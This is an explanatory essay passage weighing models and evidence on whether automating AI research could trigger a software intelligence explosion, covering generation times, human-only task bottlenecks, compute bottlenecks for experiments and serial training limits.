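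In the equation for automated research, any r above 1 makes efficiency infinite at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that this result depends on details of the equation that may not hold in reality. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while the other papers use it for λ/β. For computer chips, λ/β is 5 and Ord's exponent is 1.8. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values are not otherwise comparable.

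Ord begins by asking what happens if the pace of improvement is not a power of A. His main example is:

dA/dt = A · log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which increases without limit as A grows, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A grows so slowly with A that A stays finite at every date. A quantity whose number of zeros doubles each year grows this way, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, 100 million and 10 quadrillion.

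Such an equation could describe AI research if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number. In a 2003 discussion that Ord cites, Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this kind of growth to the infinite kind because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord considers the case narrow, because a little more duplication, or ideas that get a little harder to find, would end this kind of growth.

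His second argument applies much more widely. A laboratory has to finish an improvement before it can use it, so progress comes in steps, but the equation treats it as continuous. Each step adds a finite amount, so capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many steps come before it. That requires the generation time to approach zero.

The generation time also has to approach zero quickly enough. In the example above, generation times of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on add up to 24 months. If the second system instead made research twice as fast as at the start, the third three times as fast and the fourth four times as fast, the generation times would be 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so there would be no date by which infinitely many generations had passed. The first hundred would take a little over five years.

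Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit over successive generations. Each generation can even add less capability than the one before, as long as the gains don't shrink so fast that their total stays finite.

He illustrates this with two extreme cases. Example numbers show that whether capability grows to infinity has little to do with how dangerous it is. In both cases, capability starts at 1 and the first generation takes 12 months.

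| | Generation times that shrink as 1/n | Generation times that shrink as 1/n^1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in generation n | Capability A is multiplied by 2^A | Capability rises by 1/n |
| Capability after about two years | A number with 620 digits | About 3 |
| Capability after ten years | Far too large to write out | About 11 |
| Does it ever become infinite? | No | Yes, after about a century |

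Nobody would worry more about the right-hand column, because the practical concern is how far and how fast capability rises before some limit takes effect.

The argument about generation time is more useful for finding that limit. Ord thinks it very unlikely that any laboratory could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The steps in AI development that take only seconds, such as rewriting the software around a model, improve a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains if the model itself did not change. If generation time has a minimum and each generation multiplies capability by the same factor, growth eventually becomes exponential.

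Ord expects something like this. Progress would start at the exponential pace that human researchers can sustain, accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, continue at a much faster exponential pace, and finally level off. The series 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 follows the first three of these phases. So r can be above 1 even if the acceleration lasts only a few generations.

Growth can keep accelerating even if there is a minimum generation time. If successive three-month generations multiplied capability by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time would fall from 3 months to 1.5 and then to 0.75. Growth could keep speeding up this way without ever becoming infinite, so a falling doubling time alone does not show that an infinity is approaching.

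For the same reason, a few years of data cannot show what kind of growth is under way. In Ord's example, capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, capability would rise about 310-fold in a year but would still be finite at every later date. The long-run outcome depends on what happens at levels of capability that nobody has reached, and weak growth at one level can give way to strong growth at another. Ord accepts a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants evidence about how r is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for a model's long initial training and for the later training in which it practises tasks that a machine can score.

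## Whether the human share can shrink fast enough

If people must always do a fixed share of the work, that share caps how much AI can speed up research, and progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find. But AI keeps taking over tasks, and the cap rises as the human share falls. Under Amdahl's law, research can go at most 10 times as fast when people must do 10 percent of the work, and 1,000 times as fast when they must do 0.1 percent. If the share keeps falling towards zero, the cap rises without limit, so research could accelerate without end even if some tasks always need a person.

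The human share of the work also has to fall fast enough for research to keep accelerating. In the laboratory from the previous section, each AI system doubles the speed of research, each generation needs 50 percent more work than the last, and people must do a quarter of the work at first. With a fixed share, progress slowed from the fourth generation on. If the share instead falls by a fifth each generation, the generations take 12, 9, 6.8, 5.2, 6.2, 7.5 and 9 months, so progress still slows, but later and more gradually. If it falls by two fifths each generation, human work doesn't limit the pace until the ninth generation, when people do 0.4 percent of the work. After that, each generation takes 90 percent as long as the one before, so progress keeps accelerating.

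In this example, the work grows by 50 percent, and the human share must fall by a third for the cap to rise by the same amount.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

In an October 2026 model, Tadepalli works out the general condition for a laboratory with fixed numbers of people and chips. Better AI technology shrinks the human share, which Tadepalli calls a gain in capability. It also gets more research work out of each chip on the tasks AI already does, which is a gain in efficiency. The model has six main symbols.

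| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Level of AI technology, which grows according to the standard equation for research progress |
| λ | Percentage by which the pace of progress rises when research output rises by 1 percent |
| β | Percentage by which growth slows when A rises by 1 percent, because ideas get harder to find |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between research tasks, here between 0 and 1 |
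| η (eta) | Percentage by which AI's research work per chip rises when A rises by 1 percent |
| μ (mu) | Percentage by which the human share falls when A rises by 1 percent |

Progress keeps accelerating if, and only if, both of these hold:

λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

To see why, suppose A rises by 1 percent. AI then supplies η percent more research labour. The ceiling set by human-only tasks rises by μ/(1 − σ) percent, because people can concentrate on fewer tasks and AI's output partly makes up for theirs. In the long run, research output grows only as fast as the slower of the two. Multiplying that slower rate by λ gives the effect on the pace of progress, which has to exceed β.

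The efficiency condition generalizes the threshold from the previous section. If A measures how efficiently AI uses its chips, η is 1 and the condition becomes λ > β. The capability condition is new, and it is easier to meet when σ is higher. If AI took over the last human-only task, only the efficiency condition would remain.

Making AI more efficient cannot keep research accelerating by itself. As research output approaches the limit set by tasks only humans can do, making AI cheaper adds almost nothing, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

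Making AI capable of more tasks is not enough to keep research accelerating, because the laboratory runs out of AI labour. For example, a laboratory might have 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 5,000. At σ = 0.5, its output would equal that of 3,300 researchers if AI could do half the tasks, 5,300 if it could do 70 percent, and 6,000 if it could do 83 percent. Automating more tasks after that would add nothing, since people and AI together supply only 6,000 researchers' worth of work. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among the automated researchers. Without those gains, the number of researchers is fixed while the research gets harder.

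This differs from the history of the wider economy, where Jones and Tonetti found that automating new tasks mattered more than improving the machines for tasks already automated. Businesses could buy more machines for each new task, whereas a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to spread them over more tasks.

Both conditions concern the long run, so if one fails, progress may still accelerate for a while before the limit takes effect. If both hold, A becomes infinite at a finite date. This result is open to Ord's objection that a laboratory cannot make its generation time arbitrarily short.

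### From task lengths to an automated share

Because A has no natural unit, Tadepalli tests the two conditions with two ratios of growth rates, both of which must be above 1. One is the efficiency returns, which are r from the previous section. The other is the capability returns, which are the number of times the ceiling doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

The efficiency returns are 1.07, the previous section's estimate for AI laboratories. Half the weight in the efficiency figure goes to a study that found the computing models need to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. The other half goes to three studies of training. Two found that efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.7 a year, but the third found growth of only about 9 percent a year once it excluded improvements whose value depends on training at larger scale.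 If only the remaining improvements continued with fixed chips, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1.

For capability, Tadepalli needs the share of research that AI can do, but there is no public list of research tasks to count it from. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories and rated how far each is automated, but has published only aggregate shares. Tadepalli therefore uses task lengths and time horizons to estimate how fast the share changes.

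The method assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none that take longer. The human share is then the fraction of working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon. Tadepalli assumes that this fraction follows a Pareto distribution for long tasks, falling in proportion to T^(−k) as the task length T rises. The tail index k, which describes how quickly long tasks become rare, is 1.31 when fitted to the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60 percent, of the remaining human work. If people still did 40 percent of the work at a horizon of 8 hours, they would do 16 percent at 16 hours, 6.5 percent at 32 hours and 2.6 percent at 64 hours.

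METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, but part of that growth came from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software. On that basis, software alone doubles the horizon about every 285 days, almost exactly the time AI laboratories have taken to double their staff.

Each doubling of research input has therefore produced software improvements that roughly doubled the horizon and automated about 60 percent of the remaining human work. With σ at 0.61, this raises the ceiling about 11-fold, or 3.45 doublings. One doubling would have been enough, which requires the human share to fall by only 24 percent.

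### What the simulations found

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from their plausible ranges.

| | Best estimate | 95% range | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because the draws come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence and the calculation assumes that the model is right. The data also combine sources that cover different periods. For instance, the main efficiency study covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures go back to late 2022.

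The more robust finding is that efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress meets both conditions, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

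If this is right, human-only tasks are not the main obstacle to a software intelligence explosion, because AI takes them over faster than the explosion requires. Only 7 percent of the draws meet the efficiency condition but fail because the human share shrinks too slowly. This counts against the human bottleneck argument, but the capability estimate is the more speculative half of the calculation. In the simulations, the median capability returns are only 2.01, because the ranges for k and σ extend further below the best estimates than above them.

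### Four assumptions behind the capability estimate

Tadepalli measures the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it, which works poorly for judgement. Choosing between two research directions may take a minute, so the method counts it as a task that was automated long ago. Yet in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that could do days of engineering chose badly when their first ideas failed. The method's error matters little if such choices take people only a minute, because that hardly slows a project down, but it matters more if good judgement takes weeks of reading and trying things out.

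METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes research hard. Of the 16 kinds of messiness METR looks for, the average task has 3.2 and no task has more than 8. The tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and require little outside context. Horizons measured on them may grow at a different rate from horizons for open-ended research.

The second assumption is that a single threshold separates the tasks AI can do from those it cannot. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. But GPT-6, they note, fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI can therefore complete one task and fail another that takes experts just as long.

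A task also counts as automated under this threshold when AI succeeds half the time, which isn't good enough if nobody can tell the successes from the failures. Tadepalli replies that the method uses only the growth rate of the horizon, which METR found to be the same at 80 percent reliability. This is a good reply for the long run, but the delay can be considerable. If AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, its horizon at 99 percent reliability is about a 69th of its horizon at 50 percent. At the recent rate of growth, the 99 percent horizon would take 2.2 years to reach the current 50 percent horizon.

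The third assumption, that the Pareto tail continues, has the least data behind it. The estimate of k comes from 15 tasks longer than four hours, and none took people more than 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli starts the fit at one hour instead of four, k falls from 1.31 to 0.52. A study of open-source developers gives 1.87, but METR asked them for tasks of at most two hours, so very long ones are missing. The next table shows the capability returns at these values of k, with the other inputs at their best estimates.

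| k | Remaining human work automated per doubling of the horizon | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 1.31 | 60% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 1.87 | 73% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.9 |

The capability condition holds even under Amdahl's law (σ = 0) if k is 1.31, and at the lowest k if σ is 0.61. It fails only when k and σ are both low. That could well be the case, since Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 for the whole economy, and Tadepalli notes that no estimate of σ exists for AI and human research labour.

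The true k could also be lower than any in the table. METR can only time tasks that it can pay people to finish, so its data contain no month-long projects, and leaving out the longest tasks makes long tasks look rarer than they are. GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, includes some that take hundreds of hours. Tadepalli gets an index of 1.34 from it, but this is an index for tasks, not working hours, so it isn't comparable with the 1.31. In a true Pareto tail, the index for hours is lower by exactly 1, because the longest tasks make up a larger share of the hours than of the tasks. An index of 0.34 would mean that each doubling of the horizon automates only 21 percent of the remaining work, and the capability returns would be about 0.9. Most of these occupations have little in common with AI research, so 0.34 is not a better estimate. But the capability condition clearly depends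 on how much research consists of very long tasks, and nobody has measured that.

The model may also underestimate AI. If AI becomes better than the best human researchers at choosing research directions, Tadepalli counts this only as an efficiency gain on one task. The model therefore cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, which some forecasters expect.

### A human share that stops at 1 percent

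The fourth assumption is that no task stays with people forever. In the model, the human share always approaches zero, but a laboratory or government could decide to reserve some tasks for people, however capable AI becomes.

Suppose people do 40 percent of the work now, and each doubling of the horizon automates 60 percent of what they still do. In one case, this continues indefinitely. In the other, people always have to do 1 percent of the work, and AI gradually takes over the other 39 percent. The table gives the upper limit on research output, as a multiple of what people would produce alone, with σ at 0.5.

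| Doublings of the horizon | Human share, nothing reserved | Ceiling | Human share, 1% reserved | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 6 | 40% | 6 |
| 2 | 6.5% | 236 | 7.3% | 185 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 8,900 | 2.0% | 2,400 |
| 6 | 0.17% | 337,000 | 1.2% | 7,300 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 480 million | 1.0% | 9,900 |

If 1 percent of tasks are reserved for humans, the ceiling can never pass 10,000. Better AI can then no longer shrink the human share, so μ falls to zero and the capability condition fails. Progress must eventually slow, no matter how efficient AI becomes. This holds for any permanent human share, even one in a million, as long as σ is below 1 and the number of people stays fixed.

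This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because research output could grow several thousandfold before the tasks reserved for humans held it back. If λ is 0.5, a 10,000-fold increase in output makes progress 100 times as fast at a given level of difficulty. For steps such as a required approval, σ is closer to zero, so the ceiling is 100-fold for research output and tenfold for the pace of progress.

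The limit would also be hard to detect in advance, because after two doublings of the horizon the human shares in the two cases differ by less than one percentage point, even though acceleration continues endlessly in only one of them. And if a human share is permanent only because people decided to keep it, it could end when they change that decision.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

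Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed, which is reasonable over a year or two. Over longer periods, AI could also improve chip research, and the money it earns could pay for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include both effects in a model with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output finances more research in all sectors. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if none could do so alone. For example, if software feedback offset only 70 percent of the growing difficulty of software research, extra computing from the chip sector could offset the rest.

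In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues call simple, software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5 percent automated, yet growth reaches a singularity, the point at which it becomes infinite, within six years. This simulation leaves no human-only tasks in software research. For the case where some remain, they separately find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

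Bazzichi and colleagues contrast this with the work of Aghion, Jones and Tonetti, in which the slow-improving tasks hold growth back. The two results are compatible. A slow-improving task holds growth back while humans still do it, and the disagreement is mostly about how long that will be. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and universities, consider Bazzichi and colleagues' result indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion. They add that no empirical data exist on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly those tasks would hold progress back.

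More chips would help most with the condition that looks harder to meet in Tadepalli's calibration. Doubling the number of chips doubles the supply of AI labour, just as doubling efficiency does. But the hardware loop is slower than the software loop because, as Chan and colleagues point out, better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

### Restrepo's bottleneck work and the physical reply

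In the formula Tadepalli uses, every human-only task eventually limits research, because σ is below 1 for all of them. The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, allows for tasks that do not limit growth. He calls a kind of work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it to grow without limit too. His examples for the whole economy include producing energy and advancing science. He calls other work, such as arts and crafts or hospitality, supplementary, because output can grow forever while the amount of that work stays the same and its price stays bounded.

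The distinction between supplementary and bottleneck work is also useful for AI research. When mathematicians read a machine-checked proof to understand it, their reading is supplementary if AI can build on the theorem without waiting for them. A permanent human share of the work limits acceleration only if some of that share is bottleneck work.

Restrepo argues that machines will eventually do all bottleneck work. He assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. If people kept one kind of bottleneck work to themselves, the machines' part would grow with computing while the human part stayed the same size, so an extra hour of human work would become ever more valuable. Eventually that hour would be worth more than the computing needed to replace it, however much that was. People could still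 do such work alongside machines, but their number would no longer limit output.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but "eventually" could mean a long time. In *Discussion*, a published comment, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision can already do, which found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation fell by half every year. They also object that people pay to watch athletes because the athletes are human, so no amount of computing could replace them. But they don't think this shows that human tasks must limit growth, because AI only has to be able to do some set of tasks that is enough to keep output growing.

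In Restrepo's model, all bottleneck work in science is automated, but he does not predict an intelligence explosion. Science advances at a pace set by the growth of computing, which can be exponential but does not lead to a singularity. He takes the growth of computing as given and assumes that the amount needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling. In Tadepalli's terms, η then drops to zero and the efficiency condition fails. So removing every human bottleneck is not enough for acceleration if the computing AI needs for each task stops falling.

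Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, replies that some bottleneck work is physical, and that such work is far harder for machines than thinking. He divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and assumes that some physical tasks would take infinite computing power to automate. In his model, people therefore keep those tasks forever, and a constant share of income continues to go to labour.

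This conclusion depends on physical work requiring infinite computing, or on a limit to the supply of computing. In Bara's own example, automating an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as automating an hour of cognitive work, and the supply of computing grows by about 22 percent a year. Machines take over all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after 92. A large but finite computing requirement therefore delays automation by decades but doesn't prevent it. The example's requirement for physical work, 10^21 operations per hour of labour, is within the range of estimates for what a human brain performs in an hour. Since people do physical work with their brains, it is hard to see why automating it should require infinite computing, although building enough capable robots could be a separate obstacle.

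The physical tasks in Bara's model also don't stop growth. He sets σ between cognitive and physical work at 1, the value at which human tasks impose no ceiling. If the number of workers and their productivity stayed constant and computing grew at the rate in his example, output would still grow by about 10 percent a year. With σ below 1, a fixed amount of physical labour would cap output, as it does in the other models. Whatever the value of σ, the argument that physical tasks limit growth applies more to feedback through chips, which requires factories and power plants, than to a laboratory that improves its algorithms on computers it already owns.

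## Limits that remain when no task needs a human

Suppose AI can do every task in AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. But the AI researchers would still need computing power for their experiments and would have to wait for the results, and many of them might pursue the same idea.

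### Whether experiments set the pace

Researchers usually have to test a new training method to learn whether it works, and tests use computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how this need for computing power could prevent such an explosion. Millions of AI systems doing research could make each experiment more informative, but only up to a point. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, so each advance would need more experiments than the last, and with a fixed number of chips, progress would slow.

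The constant-elasticity formula makes this precise, here with two inputs instead of many tasks:

pace = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing for experiments and L is research labour, both as multiples of today's amounts. ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, through σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The halves appear because Forethought gives the two inputs equal weight. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit. With computing fixed at K = 1, the pace of progress therefore can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

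| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | Unlimited |

Epoch AI took ρ = −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing and argued that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Other estimates from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Forethought thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so the ceiling would be at least about 30 times today's pace.

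Forethought also concludes that, within this range, scarce computing makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table doesn't quite support this, because with 1,000 times the labour, progress is already three times slower at ρ = −0.2 than at ρ = 0.

Acceleration can also fail long before the pace gets near its ceiling. At the start, 1 percent more labour raises the pace by 0.5 percent. At ρ = −0.2, this falls to 0.2 percent once labour has grown 1,000-fold. The returns to research, r, are multiplied by 0.5 at the start and by 0.2 later, so the estimate of 1.89 for language models would become 0.95 and then 0.38, both below the threshold of 1 for acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing a weight of two thirds instead of a half. That weight produces the threefold reduction described earlier even at σ =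 1, where the pace has no ceiling.

### Whether better algorithms make experiments cheaper

These calculations assume that a fixed number of chips means a fixed number of experiments. Forethought objects that experiments need less computing as algorithms improve. If a new algorithm needs half the computing, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments with models of the same capability. K and L both double, so the pace doubles whatever the value of ρ. The threshold for acceleration is then r > 1 again, with no reduction for scarce computing.

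A sceptic can answer that needing less computing for old experiments helps little, because researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1 percent of the computing used to train the laboratory's best model. When algorithms improve, the laboratory trains a better model with the same computing, so a useful experiment still takes as much computing as before.

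Forethought points out that the number of such near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of computing. Progress in algorithms did not slow. This is some evidence against the sceptic, but research staff grew quickly over the same period and may have made up for the loss. An individual laboratory may also have been able to run no fewer experiments than before, if it raised its spending on them along with its spending on training.

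A better reply is that the laboratory can stop enlarging its largest model. It could improve algorithms at a fixed scale, where each improvement reduces the compute needed for the next experiment, and postpone the gains from scale. This works only if discoveries at the smaller scale carry over to the larger one.

The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale tend to take the most computing to find and validate. Some methods also show no benefit in small models. Training on human ratings of a model's answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory restricted to those earlier models might have discarded the idea. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from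 very small experiments, and that further research could improve the extrapolation. They consider the evidence on computing mixed, and say that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

AI researchers could also choose better experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts. It treats better judgement as a separate feedback channel, because each unit of experimental computing then yields more progress. This gain adds to any gain from running more AI researchers, but it must eventually run out, since even a perfectly chosen experiment gives limited information.

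Forethought gives other reasons to distrust estimates from the rest of the economy. Most studies compare businesses whose ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure effects soon after the ratio changes. Over longer periods, businesses find new ways to use plentiful labour, and estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Fast AI researchers might make such changes to a laboratory in weeks.

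The studies also account only for extra workers, not for better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. That speedup is about the ceiling at ρ = −0.4, and it doesn't require anyone better than the best human.

One of Forethought's reasons is weaker. It rejects most of the economic estimates because a ceiling below 10 seems implausible, but this relies on intuition about the point in dispute. Forethought acknowledges the uncertainty and puts the chance of an explosion despite scarce computing at 10 to 40 percent. An explosion here means that better software does as much in under a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training computation.

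### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ between computing and labour in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use σ percent more computing per employee.

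The inputs in the first version of the model are labour and computing. The second version replaces computing with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research computing divided by the computing used to train the company's models. The table gives σ for the full data and for three of the checks.

| Data | Computing as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
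| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first version implies that AI researchers could largely make up for scarce computing, while the second implies that adding more of them would achieve nothing without more experiments.

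The two versions give different results because computing became much cheaper relative to wages while training runs became much larger. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. If computing is the input, they were replacing labour with something that had become cheaper. If near-frontier experiments are the input, the price of each one rose faster than wages and the companies paid it anyway, which suggests that they had no good substitute.

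The choice matters because σ determines when fully automated research accelerates in Whitfill and Wu's theory. If σ is above 1, research accelerates when λ is greater than β, the threshold from the standard equation. If σ is below 1, it accelerates only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. They consider a negative β implausible because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers. But the theory holds research computing fixed and leaves out the possibility that better algorithms let experiments use less computing, so a σ below 1 is less decisive evidence against acceleration than it looks.

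Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. It also means that the second version in effect uses training computing to explain training computing per employee, so its near-perfect fit is no evidence that it is right. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

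The first estimate is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe the results of all their checks as similar, but with different computing prices σ falls from above 1 to 0.89. With equal weights, that would cap progress at roughly 300 times today's pace. They also point out that if the first estimate were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed it. The data therefore don't settle whether scarce computing can prevent an explosion. Settling that would require finding out how large an experiment has to be before its result is useful.

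### Five researchers and three imaginary companies

Researchers who run experiments might know better how much their work depends on computing. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) presents interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewees had to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. Research labour would grow 900-fold, while computing for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

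Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. The table gives their estimates of how long the automated company would need to make a given amount of ordinary progress.

| Researcher | Estimate for a shorter period | Estimate for a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years (1.5 times as fast) | 30 years in 10 (3 times) |
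| 2 | 5 years in 18 months (3.3 times) | – |
| 3 | – | 60 years in 3 (20 times) |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 years (10 times) | 10 years in 3 or 4 (about 3 times) |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year (3 times) | 10 years in 1 or 2 (5 to 10 times) |

Forethought summarises these as a speedup of 2 to 20 times. That is far less than 900, but it hardly narrows down σ, because in the formula above, 900 times the labour makes progress twice as fast at ρ = −1, 10 times at −0.2 and 17 times at −0.1. Researcher 4 expected the speedup to shrink over a longer period, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow.

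They also disagreed about how much computing AI could save. Researcher 1 thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would make the experimental part of a project 5 percent faster, while researcher 3 thought it would make that part ten times faster. Small experiments mostly require programming time, so cheap AI labour would allow many more of them. Large experiments would benefit less, because researchers usually fix the bugs at small scale first.

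The five interviewees came from the interviewers' professional networks, so they are not a representative sample, and Forethought expects them to be more optimistic about rapid progress than most. They also estimated how fast research would go, not whether it would keep accelerating, because the copies in the scenario never improve.

A thought experiment on the same question reduces labour instead of increasing it. It compares three companies that each have about 10 million chip-years of computing.

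| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 of median ability | 4,000 of mixed ability | 200,000 of the highest ability |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents a laboratory whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. They do 50 years of work in a calendar year, but to them the chips seem 50 times slower. The slow company would surely achieve much less in its week than the normal company in its year, perhaps a tenth as much. The step from the normal company to the automated one is similar, so by symmetry the automated company should make progress at least ten times as fast as the normal one, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who expects a smaller gain has to explain why labour would stop mattering at just the level that today's companies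 have reached.

One possible explanation is that today's methods suit today's mix of labour and computing. The slow company has 625,000 chips per researcher and less time than a large training run takes, so it would struggle if someone created it tomorrow. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have developed other methods, such as training runs that finish in a day, and would do better. The automated company would also need time to adapt, in its case to scarce computing.

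The two cases are also not symmetrical, because researchers at current laboratories want more computing than they have, while the slow company's researchers could not use all of theirs. Extra labour would therefore help the slow company far more than it would help a laboratory where experiments already wait for chips. This doesn't refute a tenfold speedup, but it means the thought experiment can't establish one by symmetry alone.

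### Steps that have to wait for earlier steps

A laboratory with unlimited chips would still have to wait for its experiments. Training a model takes a long sequence of updates, each starting from the result of the one before. If a run makes a million updates in 90 days, each update takes about 8 seconds. More chips can share the arithmetic within an update, but they also have to exchange results, so the time per update can't fall to zero. The laboratory can use additional chips to start other runs, but that won't make the first run finish sooner.

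If AI researchers think 30 times as fast as people, a one-day experiment is as long a wait for them as a month-long experiment would be for a human researcher. They can work on other ideas in the meantime, but not on ideas that depend on the result.

Better algorithms can reduce the number of training steps. If a method reaches the same level in half as many steps, the 90-day run takes 45 days. AI researchers can also stop failing experiments early, avoid bugs that force them to repeat runs, and test more ideas on small models that train quickly. Chan and colleagues, who estimate that the largest training runs take three months or more, note that a laboratory can avoid them by repeatedly training an existing model further instead of starting a new one from scratch. They add that nobody knows how far such methods can go, and that direct evidence on this limit is lacking.

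For a fixed algorithm, once the laboratory has divided the arithmetic among as many chips as is useful, only faster chips and faster connections between them can shorten an update. The hardware doesn't change in a software intelligence explosion, so this minimum update time remains.

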